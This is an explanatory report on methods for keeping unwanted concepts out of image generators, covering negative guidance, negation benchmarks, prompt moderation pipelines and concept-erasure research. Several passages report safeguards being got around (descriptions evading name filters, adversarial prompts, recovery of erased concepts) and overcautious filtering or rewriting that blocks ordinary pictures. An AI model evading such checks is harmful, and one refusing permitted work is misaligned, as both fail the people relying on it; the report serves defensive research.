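| " water" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 27% | 88% |

The subtraction makes merlot much less likely but doesn't exclude it. The same is true of images, but there the program can't pick out a "merlot" token, so it has to adjust all the pixels at once.

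### Why the push is weakest where it matters

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, trace the weakness of negative prompts to the constant w. Exact avoidance, as in text, multiplies each picture's probability by the probability that it lacks the concept. Let p be the probability that the unfinished picture shows the concept. Taking the gradient of log(1 − p) gives a push whose strength changes with the picture:

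strength = λ × p ÷ (1 − p)

With λ = 1, the strength is about 0.01 when p is 0.01, exactly 1 when p is 0.5, and 99 when p is 0.99. The program should therefore barely change a picture of a railway but push very hard once a wine glass begins to form.

An ordinary negative prompt uses the same w whether or not the picture contains wine. The strength of its push away from wine also depends on the difference between the model's estimates for the two prompts. These estimates are similar if a wine glass has already formed, so the push is weak, but very different if the picture shows a railway, so the push is strong. Raising w strengthens the push in both cases, so the administrator may spoil harmless pictures before w is high enough to remove the wine.

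Koulischer and colleagues' method estimates p while the image is being generated by tracking how well the unwanted concept accounts for each step. On small pictures, including handwritten digits, it removed one class more reliably than ordinary negative prompting and disturbed the other classes less. With Stable Diffusion, the push dropped to zero when the negative prompt was unrelated to the picture. Ordinary negative prompting failed completely in a simple one-dimensional example, but the researchers caution that it may not fail as badly on real images.

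### Bathrooms without bathtubs

Image generators often add things that nobody requested, such as a bathtub in "a bathroom" or a stethoscope on a doctor. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 200 cases in which the open generator FLUX-dev had drawn such an object in at least two of four pictures, then tried several ways of keeping it out. A vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, judged the results and agreed with people about the object's absence 91% of the time.

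| Method with FLUX-dev | Object absent | Fit to the prompt (1 to 5) | Image quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 14.4% | 4.69 | 4.73 |
| "Without" and the object, added to the prompt | 3.9% | 4.68 | 4.77 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 71.1% | 4.30 | 3.91 |
| Finished picture edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 86.9% | 4.64 | 4.63 |

Asking for a bathroom "without a bathtub" made bathtubs more common in the images. Using a negative prompt worked far better but lowered image quality. Editing the finished image preserved quality, but editing models tend to keep the original layout, so they had difficulty removing large features such as a window.

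Ko and colleagues apply the subtraction inside the generator, to the numbers through which the text influences each part of the picture. Let Z⁺ be these numbers for the prompt and Z⁻ the corresponding numbers for the unwanted object. Their method removes only the part of Z⁻ that lies at right angles to Z⁺:

new Z⁺ = Z⁺ − α × (Z⁻ − the part of Z⁻ along Z⁺)

In an invented example with α = 1, let Z⁺ (the bathroom) be (4, 0) and Z⁻ (the bathtub) be (3, 2). Subtracting all of Z⁻ gives (1, −2), which cuts the prompt's contribution from 4 to 1. The part of Z⁻ along Z⁺ is (3, 0), so the part at right angles is (0, 2). Subtracting only that part gives (4, −2), which keeps the bathroom at full strength and still steers the image away from the bathtub.

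Survey participants judged 70.8% of these pictures to be free of the object and true to the prompt, compared with 52.0% for the next best method. The advantage was larger with FLUX-schnell, a faster version that generates a picture in four steps. An ordinary negative prompt removed the object from 31.4% of FLUX-schnell's pictures and lowered quality to 2.46, while the new method removed it from 85.3%. The method increased the time FLUX-dev took to generate a picture from 26 seconds to 47, but generating a picture and then editing it took 154. The method needs access to the generator's internals, so an administrator who rents a closed image service can't add it.

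### A room with no elephant

Most users write "a room with no elephant" rather than using a negative prompt, and they expect the generator to leave the elephant out. Two benchmarks from late 2026 show that many generators still fail to follow such instructions.

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open image models in *NegT2IBench* with requests such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". A picture without a cup failed, so a model couldn't pass by leaving the cup out. The models used the requested colour in 85.0% of pictures but avoided the forbidden colour in only 31.3%. A generator that ignored the colour word and picked each of the benchmark's ten colours equally often would avoid red about 90% of the time. Mentioning a colour therefore seems to make the generator use it, even when the word follows "non-".

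The penalty varied by model and by type of request:

| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |

Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, did best on negated statements. This is only weak evidence that an autoregressive design helps with negation, because Janus-Pro was also worse than most of the other models on statements without negation, and a model that often draws the wrong colour will sometimes satisfy "non-red" by accident. Negation made hardly any difference for distance. When a statement placed one object near to or far from another, the images matched it 45.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the negated versions.

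In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) also tested whole objects and closed models. When a prompt said there was not an ambulance on a rural road, all three open models tested still drew one. Two of them left out a tiger when the prompt described it as "absent" from a jungle clearing. The open models generally handled a word of opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "not clean", better than "no" or "not".

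The score is how strongly a thing appears when the prompt asks for it, minus how strongly it appears when the prompt excludes it. A perfect generator would score 1. The open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 0.090, and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 3.5 times the open models' average, so it probably handles negation better.

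The low scores exaggerate how bad the generators are, because the automatic judges were poor at noticing differences. Even when a prompt asked for something, the open models' average strength was only about 0.64. But human annotators also saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts. They judged pictures from only two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, so the closed models' failure rate is unclear. Gautam and colleagues also didn't test OpenAI's Images 2.0 or its successors, which may do better.

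A language model can avoid naming the forbidden concept by describing what the image should contain. "A room with no elephant" could become "a small sitting room with two armchairs and a bare wooden floor". *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) tells its prompt-writing model to preserve everything in the request, including exclusions, but to write a prompt "describing what should appear". Filling the place where the unwanted object would go probably works best. For example, "goblets of water" leaves less room for wine than "a table" does.

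### Checking the rewrite and the picture

A rewriter can leave the forbidden concept in a prompt, so some systems check the rewritten version. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), a language model rewrites prompts that a checker has flagged, and the system uses the new prompt only if it passes a second check. This check can catch a bad rewrite, but not a forbidden concept that the image generator adds on its own.

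*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) addresses this by showing the model both the prompt and the picture. In one example, the prompt is "A cute puppy", which a text checker would pass, but the picture shows a violent scene. The model changes the prompt to "A cute puppy playing in the park", and the generator tries again. *SafeEditor* (2025) also judges the finished picture, using written policies, but asks for the smallest edit that would make it comply. Editing keeps more of the picture, although Ko and colleagues' results suggest that editing will work poorly if the forbidden concept takes up much of the scene.

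The rewriter's instructions matter as much as the checks. *SPOT* (2026) has its rewriter replace only a few short phrases, which should preserve most of the request. But its highest-priority rule requires every final prompt to describe a bright, cheerful and relaxed scene suitable for very young children. That may suit a picture-book service, but an illustrator who asks for a funeral in the rain would get a cheerful scene instead, even if the administrator only wanted to exclude violence.

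### What OpenAI and Google check

Checking prompts for names doesn't reliably keep a person or character out of an image. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom the user hadn't named, so OpenAI added refusals in ChatGPT, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that checked finished images for public figures. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) found that DALL·E's filter blocked requests that named a protected character, but a description without the name could still produce a close likeness. In tests on other generators, detecting the intended character and adding its name as a negative prompt made such likenesses less common, though the images matched the rest of the request slightly less well.

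OpenAI now checks at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a 2026 product, describes this sequence:

1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image system. In the previous version, Images 2.0, OpenAI used safety classifiers at this point.
2. A reasoning model that reads both text and pictures checks everything that goes into the image generator, including any photograph that the user wants to edit.
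3. The same reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

The second check matters for real people, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can together produce a compromising fake.

OpenAI tested both Images 2.5 models with prompts designed to get past these checks. With one of them, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe image got through for 1.09%. Unsafe images got through for 1.64% of prompts with Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance. The rate was also 1.64% in a category that combines fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with pictures of religious figures. The results have no separate category for protected characters, so an administrator can learn little from them about how well the system would enforce a ban on the Minions.

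These results also don't measure over-restriction, since every prompt in the test aimed for a forbidden image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports an older test of GPT-4o's built-in image generator that measured both unsafe output and wrongful refusals. With checks on the prompt and the picture alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases from human testers and avoided wrongful refusals in 94.1%. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the rate of avoiding unsafe output to 97.1% but lowered the rate of avoiding wrongful refusals to 85.6%.

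Google publishes less about when its checks run. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists training data filtering, several kinds of safety training and "safety filtering" in the product. It doesn't specify whether the filters examine requests, prompts or finished pictures. The policies it lists cover sexual content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, among others, but not protected characters or pictures of real people in general.

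User reports suggest that Google's restrictions have been both too loose and too strict. In *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Ricker (2025) reported that the Gemini app readily drew Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the same generator's safety filter blocked ordinary pictures of sleepwear for online shops. These individual cases don't show how often either error occurs. But they concern different concepts, so making the whole filter stricter or looser would fix one problem and probably worsen the other.

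## Can a concept be removed from the image generator itself?

Rewritten prompts, negative prompts and checks on finished pictures all leave the generator able to draw wine, and anyone can run it without them once a company has published the model's weights. Concept erasure changes the generator itself so that it no longer produces the concept. Ideally, pictures without wine would stay exactly the same.

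### Training a generator to move away from a concept

An early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only a concept's name to erase it from an existing diffusion model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used it to erase artistic styles and sexual content (*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, 2023).

The method starts with two copies of the generator. The teacher stays fixed, while the student goes through further training. Given a noisy picture, the teacher estimates the noise once with the prompt "wine" and once with an empty prompt. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, write the student's target as

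target = estimate without a prompt − η × (estimate for "wine" − estimate without a prompt)

The part in brackets is the concept's own direction, the change that the word "wine" makes to the estimate. The minus sign in front of η reverses this direction, and η sets how far the target moves away from wine. Training then reduces

loss = |student's estimate for "wine" − target|²

In an invented example with two numbers per estimate, the teacher gives (2, 2) without a prompt and (5, 3) for "wine". The difference is (3, 1), so with η = 1 the student's target is (2 − 3, 2 − 1) = (−1, 1). After training, the word "wine" pushes the picture away from wine. The effect resembles a negative prompt built into the weights, so nobody has to supply one for each picture. The formula doesn't specify what the student should draw instead.

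The website for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* describes two versions of the method. ESD-x erases a concept narrowly, with little effect on others, by changing only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. ESD-u erases more broadly by changing layers that don't read the prompt. The researchers used ESD-u to erase nudity because a generator can produce it from prompts that never mention it. An administrator who wants no wine in pictures of a Roman banquet would probably need ESD-u too.

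### Does erasure destroy knowledge or divert the prompt?

After the concept of wine has been erased from a generator, it usually responds to "wine" with a coherent picture of something else. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) points out that a generator also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. The new picture therefore doesn't show that the generator has lost its knowledge of wine, because the prompt may just no longer activate that knowledge.

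Erased concepts can often be recovered. Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, first with ordinary prompts and then in one of the tests for remaining knowledge. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts, which the generator should still draw.

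| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, test for remaining knowledge | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training. Gradient ascent trains the generator to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method first trains the generator to draw the concept more often, then changes the weights in the opposite direction.

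With ordinary prompts, all five methods seem to have worked. The other test suggests that UCE and ESD-x mostly diverted the prompt, while gradient ascent removed much more of the knowledge. But gradient ascent did the most damage, since the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about half of its pictures. Some methods did well in one test for remaining knowledge and badly in another, so an administrator shouldn't rely on a single test.

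Lu and colleagues also tracked what the generators drew as the erasure became stronger. After gradient ascent or task vectors, the generators often drew the same replacement for the concept, while after either version of ESD they drew more varied pictures. One explanation is that after gradient ascent, the prompt still steers the generator towards the concept but the generator can only draw something similar, whereas after ESD the prompt no longer steers it towards anything in particular.

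Diversion may be enough for a company that runs its own generator and checks the images, but one that publishes the weights has more reason to accept some damage to the model to remove the knowledge.

### Steering the layers that read the prompt

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) suppresses concepts in images by steering, as others do in language models. The generator draws pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A picture of a man" and "A picture of a man, baroque style". At each step of noise removal, the program records the outputs of every cross-attention layer and averages them over the picture's patches. The difference between the averages with and without the concept, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector s. The researchers used 50 pairs of prompts for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract concept such as nudity.

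When the generator draws a new picture, the program adjusts the layer's output h for each patch separately:

new h = h − max(0, β × (h · s)) × s

Setting β = 1 gives gated removal, which reduces the amount of the concept to zero. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which reverses its sign. If the wine direction s is (0.8, 0.6) and a patch's output is (5, 5), the amount of wine is 7. The program subtracts 14 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (−6.2, −3.4) and an amount of −7. The output keeps its original length, and the part at right angles to s stays the same. A patch that contains no wine, such as one in a curtain, doesn't change.

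Steering acts on what the layers compute, so it can block a character that the user describes without naming. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this with the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" after erasing Mickey Mouse. In the published examples, Mickey didn't appear in the images made with CASteer, but he did appear in those made with two earlier methods, SPM and DoCo. These few examples show that CASteer can work on such prompts, but not how often it does.

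The nudity test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that mostly lead to inappropriate pictures. A detector found 646 nude body parts in the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It found 121 after erasure with ESD-u and 7 with CASteer. Ordinary pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before.

Erasing a style or character affected others to varying degrees. After Gaintseva and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 25% of the pictures prompted for it, down from 95%. Its recognition of the other famous artists' styles also fell, from 95% to 86%. Erasing the style of the modern artist Kelly McKernan cut recognition of it from 80% to 5% and barely affected recognition of other modern artists' styles. In a test with Snoopy, ESD removed him well but also noticeably changed Mickey and SpongeBob, while SPM preserved the other characters but removed less of Snoopy.

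### Deleting related words from the prompt

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid such damage by leaving the generator unchanged. It builds a graph that connects tokens from the generator's vocabulary if their embeddings are similar enough. If the forbidden concept is "bear", the program starts at that word and spreads a score to words up to two links away, such as "grizzly" and "panda". It keeps the eight highest-scoring words, deletes prompt tokens that are closely related to them, and gives the generator the rest of the prompt.

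When Han and colleagues erased Snoopy, pictures of Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu didn't change at all, because a prompt with no words related to Snoopy reaches the generator unaltered. Choosing the right words is the difficult part. When they left out the step that selects a group of related words, Snoopy disappeared even more thoroughly, but the pictures of other characters changed drastically.

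The method erases ten concepts in 1.73 seconds, compared with more than two hours for one training-based method. But like the word filter in ORES, it can't stop the generator from adding wine to a banquet when the prompt contains no word related to wine. The graph also doesn't determine how broad the ban should be, so a ban on bears may remove pandas that the administrator wanted to allow.

### Why autoregressive generators need a different method

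ESD compares two estimates for the same noisy picture. A fair comparison is harder with an autoregressive generator, which predicts each image token from the tokens it has already produced. If it draws one picture for "Coca-Cola" and another without a prompt, the two may have nothing in common by token 500, so the difference between the two predictions reflects much more than the brand. Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid, an open autoregressive generator, on such differences, and its pictures became incoherent before the brand disappeared.

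A picture can also contain thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to the forbidden concept. Many image tokens look almost the same, so training the generator to choose one particular token penalises others that would do just as well. An earlier method, EAR, adapted ESD to these generators, but it trained on separate stretches of tokens and needed a new dataset for each concept.

Obliviate, Shakibania and colleagues' method, addresses these problems in four steps:

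1. The teacher draws a picture that contains the forbidden concept.
2. At every position in this picture, the teacher predicts the next token with and without the prompt. Both predictions start from the same preceding tokens.
3. The program combines the two sets of logits according to ESD's formula and turns the result into target probabilities.
4. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the targets at all positions at once.

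The two predictions should be similar where the picture shows plain sky, so the target changes little there. They should differ more where it shows part of a logo, and the student learns to give other tokens higher probability. In one comparison, training on all positions began to erase the concept within 20 steps, while training on isolated positions had no effect in the first 40.

On a benchmark of prompts designed to defeat erasure, Obliviate reduced Liquid's rate of explicit pictures from 91.58% to 3.15%. It also brought detection of erased brands close to zero on three generators. Obliviate can restrict a concept even though no single image token stands for it, because the student model learns to change its predictions in context.

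### Replacing one layer

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly et al., 2026) describes a method called BLOCK that works on both types of generator. Recent models have a narrow layer between the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and the part that draws the picture. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the layer's output instead of its own input.

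To erase Van Gogh's style, the program finds the features that are active for the tokens of his name. It then changes their contribution to match the output for an empty prompt. The rest of the prompt "a cat in Van Gogh style" should still reach the generator. Training the transcoder takes about 10 to 100 minutes per generator, and erasing each concept then takes about a second.

The table shows how often a model recognised the requested style or object before and after BLOCK erased it. The last column shows how often it recognised other objects after BLOCK erased one object.

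| Generator | Erased style: before, after | Erased object: before, after | Other objects: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1%, 30.4% | 94.3%, 32.0% | 94.3%, 93.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 31.8%, 11.4% | 95.3%, 6.8% | 95.3%, 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8%, 13.2% | 95.6%, 8.8% | 95.6%, 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2%, 14.6% | 96.4%, 9.8% | 96.4%, 95.7% |

Kumar and colleagues report an 88.6% success rate for erasing styles from FLUX, but the unmodified generator already failed to produce a recognisable style 68.2% of the time. The two older methods they compared scored 66% and 67%, so those methods apparently erased nothing. The results for objects are more informative because the unmodified generators drew them reliably. BLOCK removed most of the targeted objects and usually preserved the others, although Infinity-2B lost some ability to draw those other objects. On Stable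 Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed more of the targeted objects than BLOCK did but damaged other objects more.

BLOCK was less effective on styles missing from the transcoder's training data. In one test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the erased style was absent from 71% of pictures when it had been in the training data and 53% when it hadn't. Without erasure, the requested style was absent from about 38% of pictures. An administrator who wants to block an unusual concept should therefore include it in the training prompts.

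Erasing a concept also requires choosing which words to use for it. Erasing the features for "wine" affects "merlot" only if the two words share features. It may also affect "grape juice" for the same reason.

### Turning wine into milk

ESD moves the generator away from a concept without specifying what to generate instead, whereas *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) requires the administrator to name a replacement. *OPSD-Erase* erased ten common objects at once from the open generator Z-Image, replacing wine, for example, with milk.

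They argue that many erasure methods fail because they train on the wrong half-finished pictures. A method might use pictures from the original generator, for example, but the edited generator soon produces different ones, and training hasn't prepared it for those. OPSD-Erase therefore has the student generate pictures during training, starting from noise. For every half-finished picture that the student reaches, training reduces

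½ × |student's next step for "wine" − original model's next step for "milk"|²

The program adds this up over all the steps. It also trains the student to behave like the original model on prompts that don't ask for any of the erased objects, because nothing else in the training protects unrelated pictures.

| Generator | Wine still visible | Any of the ten erased objects still visible | Prompt-following score (GenEval) |
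|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Z-Image | 76% | 76% to 100% | 61.2 |
| A version of ESD | 11% | 3% to 50% | 15.2 |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0% | 60.1 |

The ranges in the third column run from the object the judge found least often to the one it found most often. Zheng and colleagues had to adapt ESD to Z-Image, and their version did worse on both counts, since it left some objects in place and ruined the generator's ability to follow prompts. Another version might do less damage.

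In a test with broader unsafe categories, the version of ESD had a lower violation rate than OPSD-Erase (1.3% compared with 4.1%). But it followed prompts much less closely, scoring 14.5 compared with 55.2 for OPSD-Erase.

OPSD-Erase also worked well on new wording. After training on English prompts to replace cats with dogs, the generator produced a cat for only 0.5% of differently worded English and Chinese prompts, compared with 52% for the version of ESD tested. This is good evidence that the method erased more than a particular word, at least for cats.

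The 0% for wine is less conclusive. The judge, a vision-language model, detected wine in only 76% of the original generator's pictures, so it may have missed some. The training prompts also made the erased object the main subject, so they didn't cover cases where it appears in the background without being requested, such as a goblet at the edge of a banquet.

The choice of replacement also matters. Zheng and colleagues replaced umbrellas with swords, but a sword would look out of place in a children's picture of a rainy street. Milk can reasonably replace wine in a glass, but not in a vineyard or a picture of communion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen replacement can teach the generator to make unnatural or biased substitutions.

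### Separating a concept before the generator has learned it

A company that knows in advance what it wants to exclude can remove pictures of it from the training data. But the generator then also loses whatever else it could have learned from them. For example, a picture of someone drinking wine contains useful information about hands, glass and candlelight. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep such pictures and try to store the forbidden part separately.

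In their method, each attention layer has separate branches with their own weights. For the caption "A dark assault rifle resting on sand", the branch for forbidden concepts receives "An assault rifle", while the shared branch receives "A dark object resting on sand". The layer adds the results:

new picture state = old state + shared contribution + forbidden contribution

The shared branch should therefore learn about sand and dark objects, and the branch for forbidden concepts should learn about rifles. After training, the company detaches the forbidden-concept branch.

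In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, the researchers treated 0 to 4 as permitted and 5 to 9 as forbidden. Only the forbidden digits had thick strokes in the training pictures. The finished generator could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, so it had learned about thickness from pictures of digits it couldn't reproduce.

The largest experiment used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures. Rajan and colleagues restricted 11 categories, including weapons and protected characters, which together appeared in about 38% of the collection. The table compares three generators. Higher scores on the two quality tests are better.

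| Training method | Restricted concept drawn on request | Protected characters drawn | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 29.06% | 33.03% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Permitted pictures only | 0.11% | 1.17% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 1.63% | 5.22% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

On DPG-Bench, Pristine regained about 61% of the image quality lost to data filtering, but on PRISM-Bench it regained only 29%. Filtering was still the best way to keep restricted concepts out. A company that cares most about keeping them out may therefore prefer filtering, which is also simpler, if it can accept worse pictures.

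Rajan and colleagues also compared Pristine with erasure after training. In an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, they permitted 131 dog-related classes and restricted the other 869. UCE reduced the rate at which the generator drew restricted classes to 7%, while Pristine reduced it to 0% and produced better pictures of dogs. But 869 is an unusually large number of concepts to erase. A company also can't use Pristine to add a restriction after training, and building a new generator because a publisher has objected to one more character would seldom make sense.

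### Concepts that the prompt never names

The ImageNet experiment also tested prompts that describe a class without naming it, such as "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybird. One type of generator drew the described class 40.21% of the time when trained on all pictures, compared with 6.20% for Pristine.

Rajan and colleagues also trained a generator on all the pictures but removed the names of restricted concepts from the captions. It drew 3% of the restricted concepts when a prompt named them, but 29.84% when a prompt described them. The generator had still learned what a ladybird looks like and could draw one from a description.

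Watermarks are even harder to prevent because users normally don't name or describe them. A generator trained on many watermarked photographs may add a similar mark to a picture of a beach. Erasing the word "watermark" from the layers that process the prompt might not help, since the prompt didn't cause the mark. An administrator would need to change how the generator draws pictures in general, as ESD-u does, or check the finished picture.

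*Concept Corrector* (2025) proposes having a vision-language model check the unfinished picture for the unwanted concept at two points during generation. If the concept is there, the program can correct the remaining steps. This can catch things that the prompt doesn't mention, but it doesn't change the generator's weights, so someone who runs the published model without the check can still produce the concept.

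### Harmless parts and a forbidden combination

An administrator may allow pictures of children and pictures of wine but forbid pictures of children drinking wine. Erasing either "child" or "wine" would remove too much. BLOCK could erase the features for both, but the generator would then have trouble drawing a school or a vineyard.

A method that redirects prompts, such as OPSD-Erase, seems better suited to this problem. An administrator could train the generator to respond to "a child drinking wine" as if the prompt were "a child drinking milk". Prompts that mention only a child or only wine could serve as the examples whose output must stay the same. Zheng and colleagues didn't test combinations, so it is unclear whether the training would change the response to the combination without also changing the responses to its parts.

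The training prompts would also have to cover many versions of the scene, such as a schoolboy with a goblet of merlot. They would need to include similar scenes that are allowed, such as a family dinner with a child and a bottle of wine where the child isn't drinking any. A list of forbidden objects can't express the ban, because it depends on the relation between the child and the wine.

### Is "unsafe" a single concept?

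Administrators often want to exclude all unsafe content. Some methods try to do this by finding a single set of directions for it and removing that set from every prompt. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested whether such a set exists in the numbers that text encoders produce.

Park and colleagues collected 30 phrases for each of seven categories, including violence, self-harm and illegal activity, and found the main directions for each. The categories overlapped about as little as unrelated harmless topics, and much less than groups of dog breeds. When they fitted a shared set of directions to six categories, it captured the seventh much less well, and adding more directions didn't close the gap.

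Removing more directions also affected harmless prompts. A classifier that recognised 94.5% of unsafe phrases wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless phrases and 27.0% of harmless phrases about subjects such as medical emergencies, historical wars and combat sports. Removing more directions also changed the meaning of this second group more than that of other harmless phrases. A larger set of directions therefore covers unsafe content that a small set misses, but removing it damages pictures of boxing matches and hospitals.

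CASteer's results are consistent with this. Its nudity vector removed nearly all the nudity that the detector could find. When Gaintseva and colleagues instead averaged the vectors for seven unsafe categories, the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%. The two tests used different measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but averaging may have weakened the direction for each category.

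Park and colleagues' alternative, CALM, compares each prompt with pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases and selects at most three relevant categories. It then moves the affected tokens just far enough towards the harmless side, or leaves the prompt unchanged if no category applies. On 379 prompts from I2P, the average rate across the seven categories fell from 37.8% to 15.9%.

The analysis covers only text encoders, so the part of a generator that draws the picture might represent unsafe content more uniformly. Until someone shows that it does, the children's story service should list alcohol, drugs and weapons separately and test each one, rather than ask to remove everything unsuitable for children.
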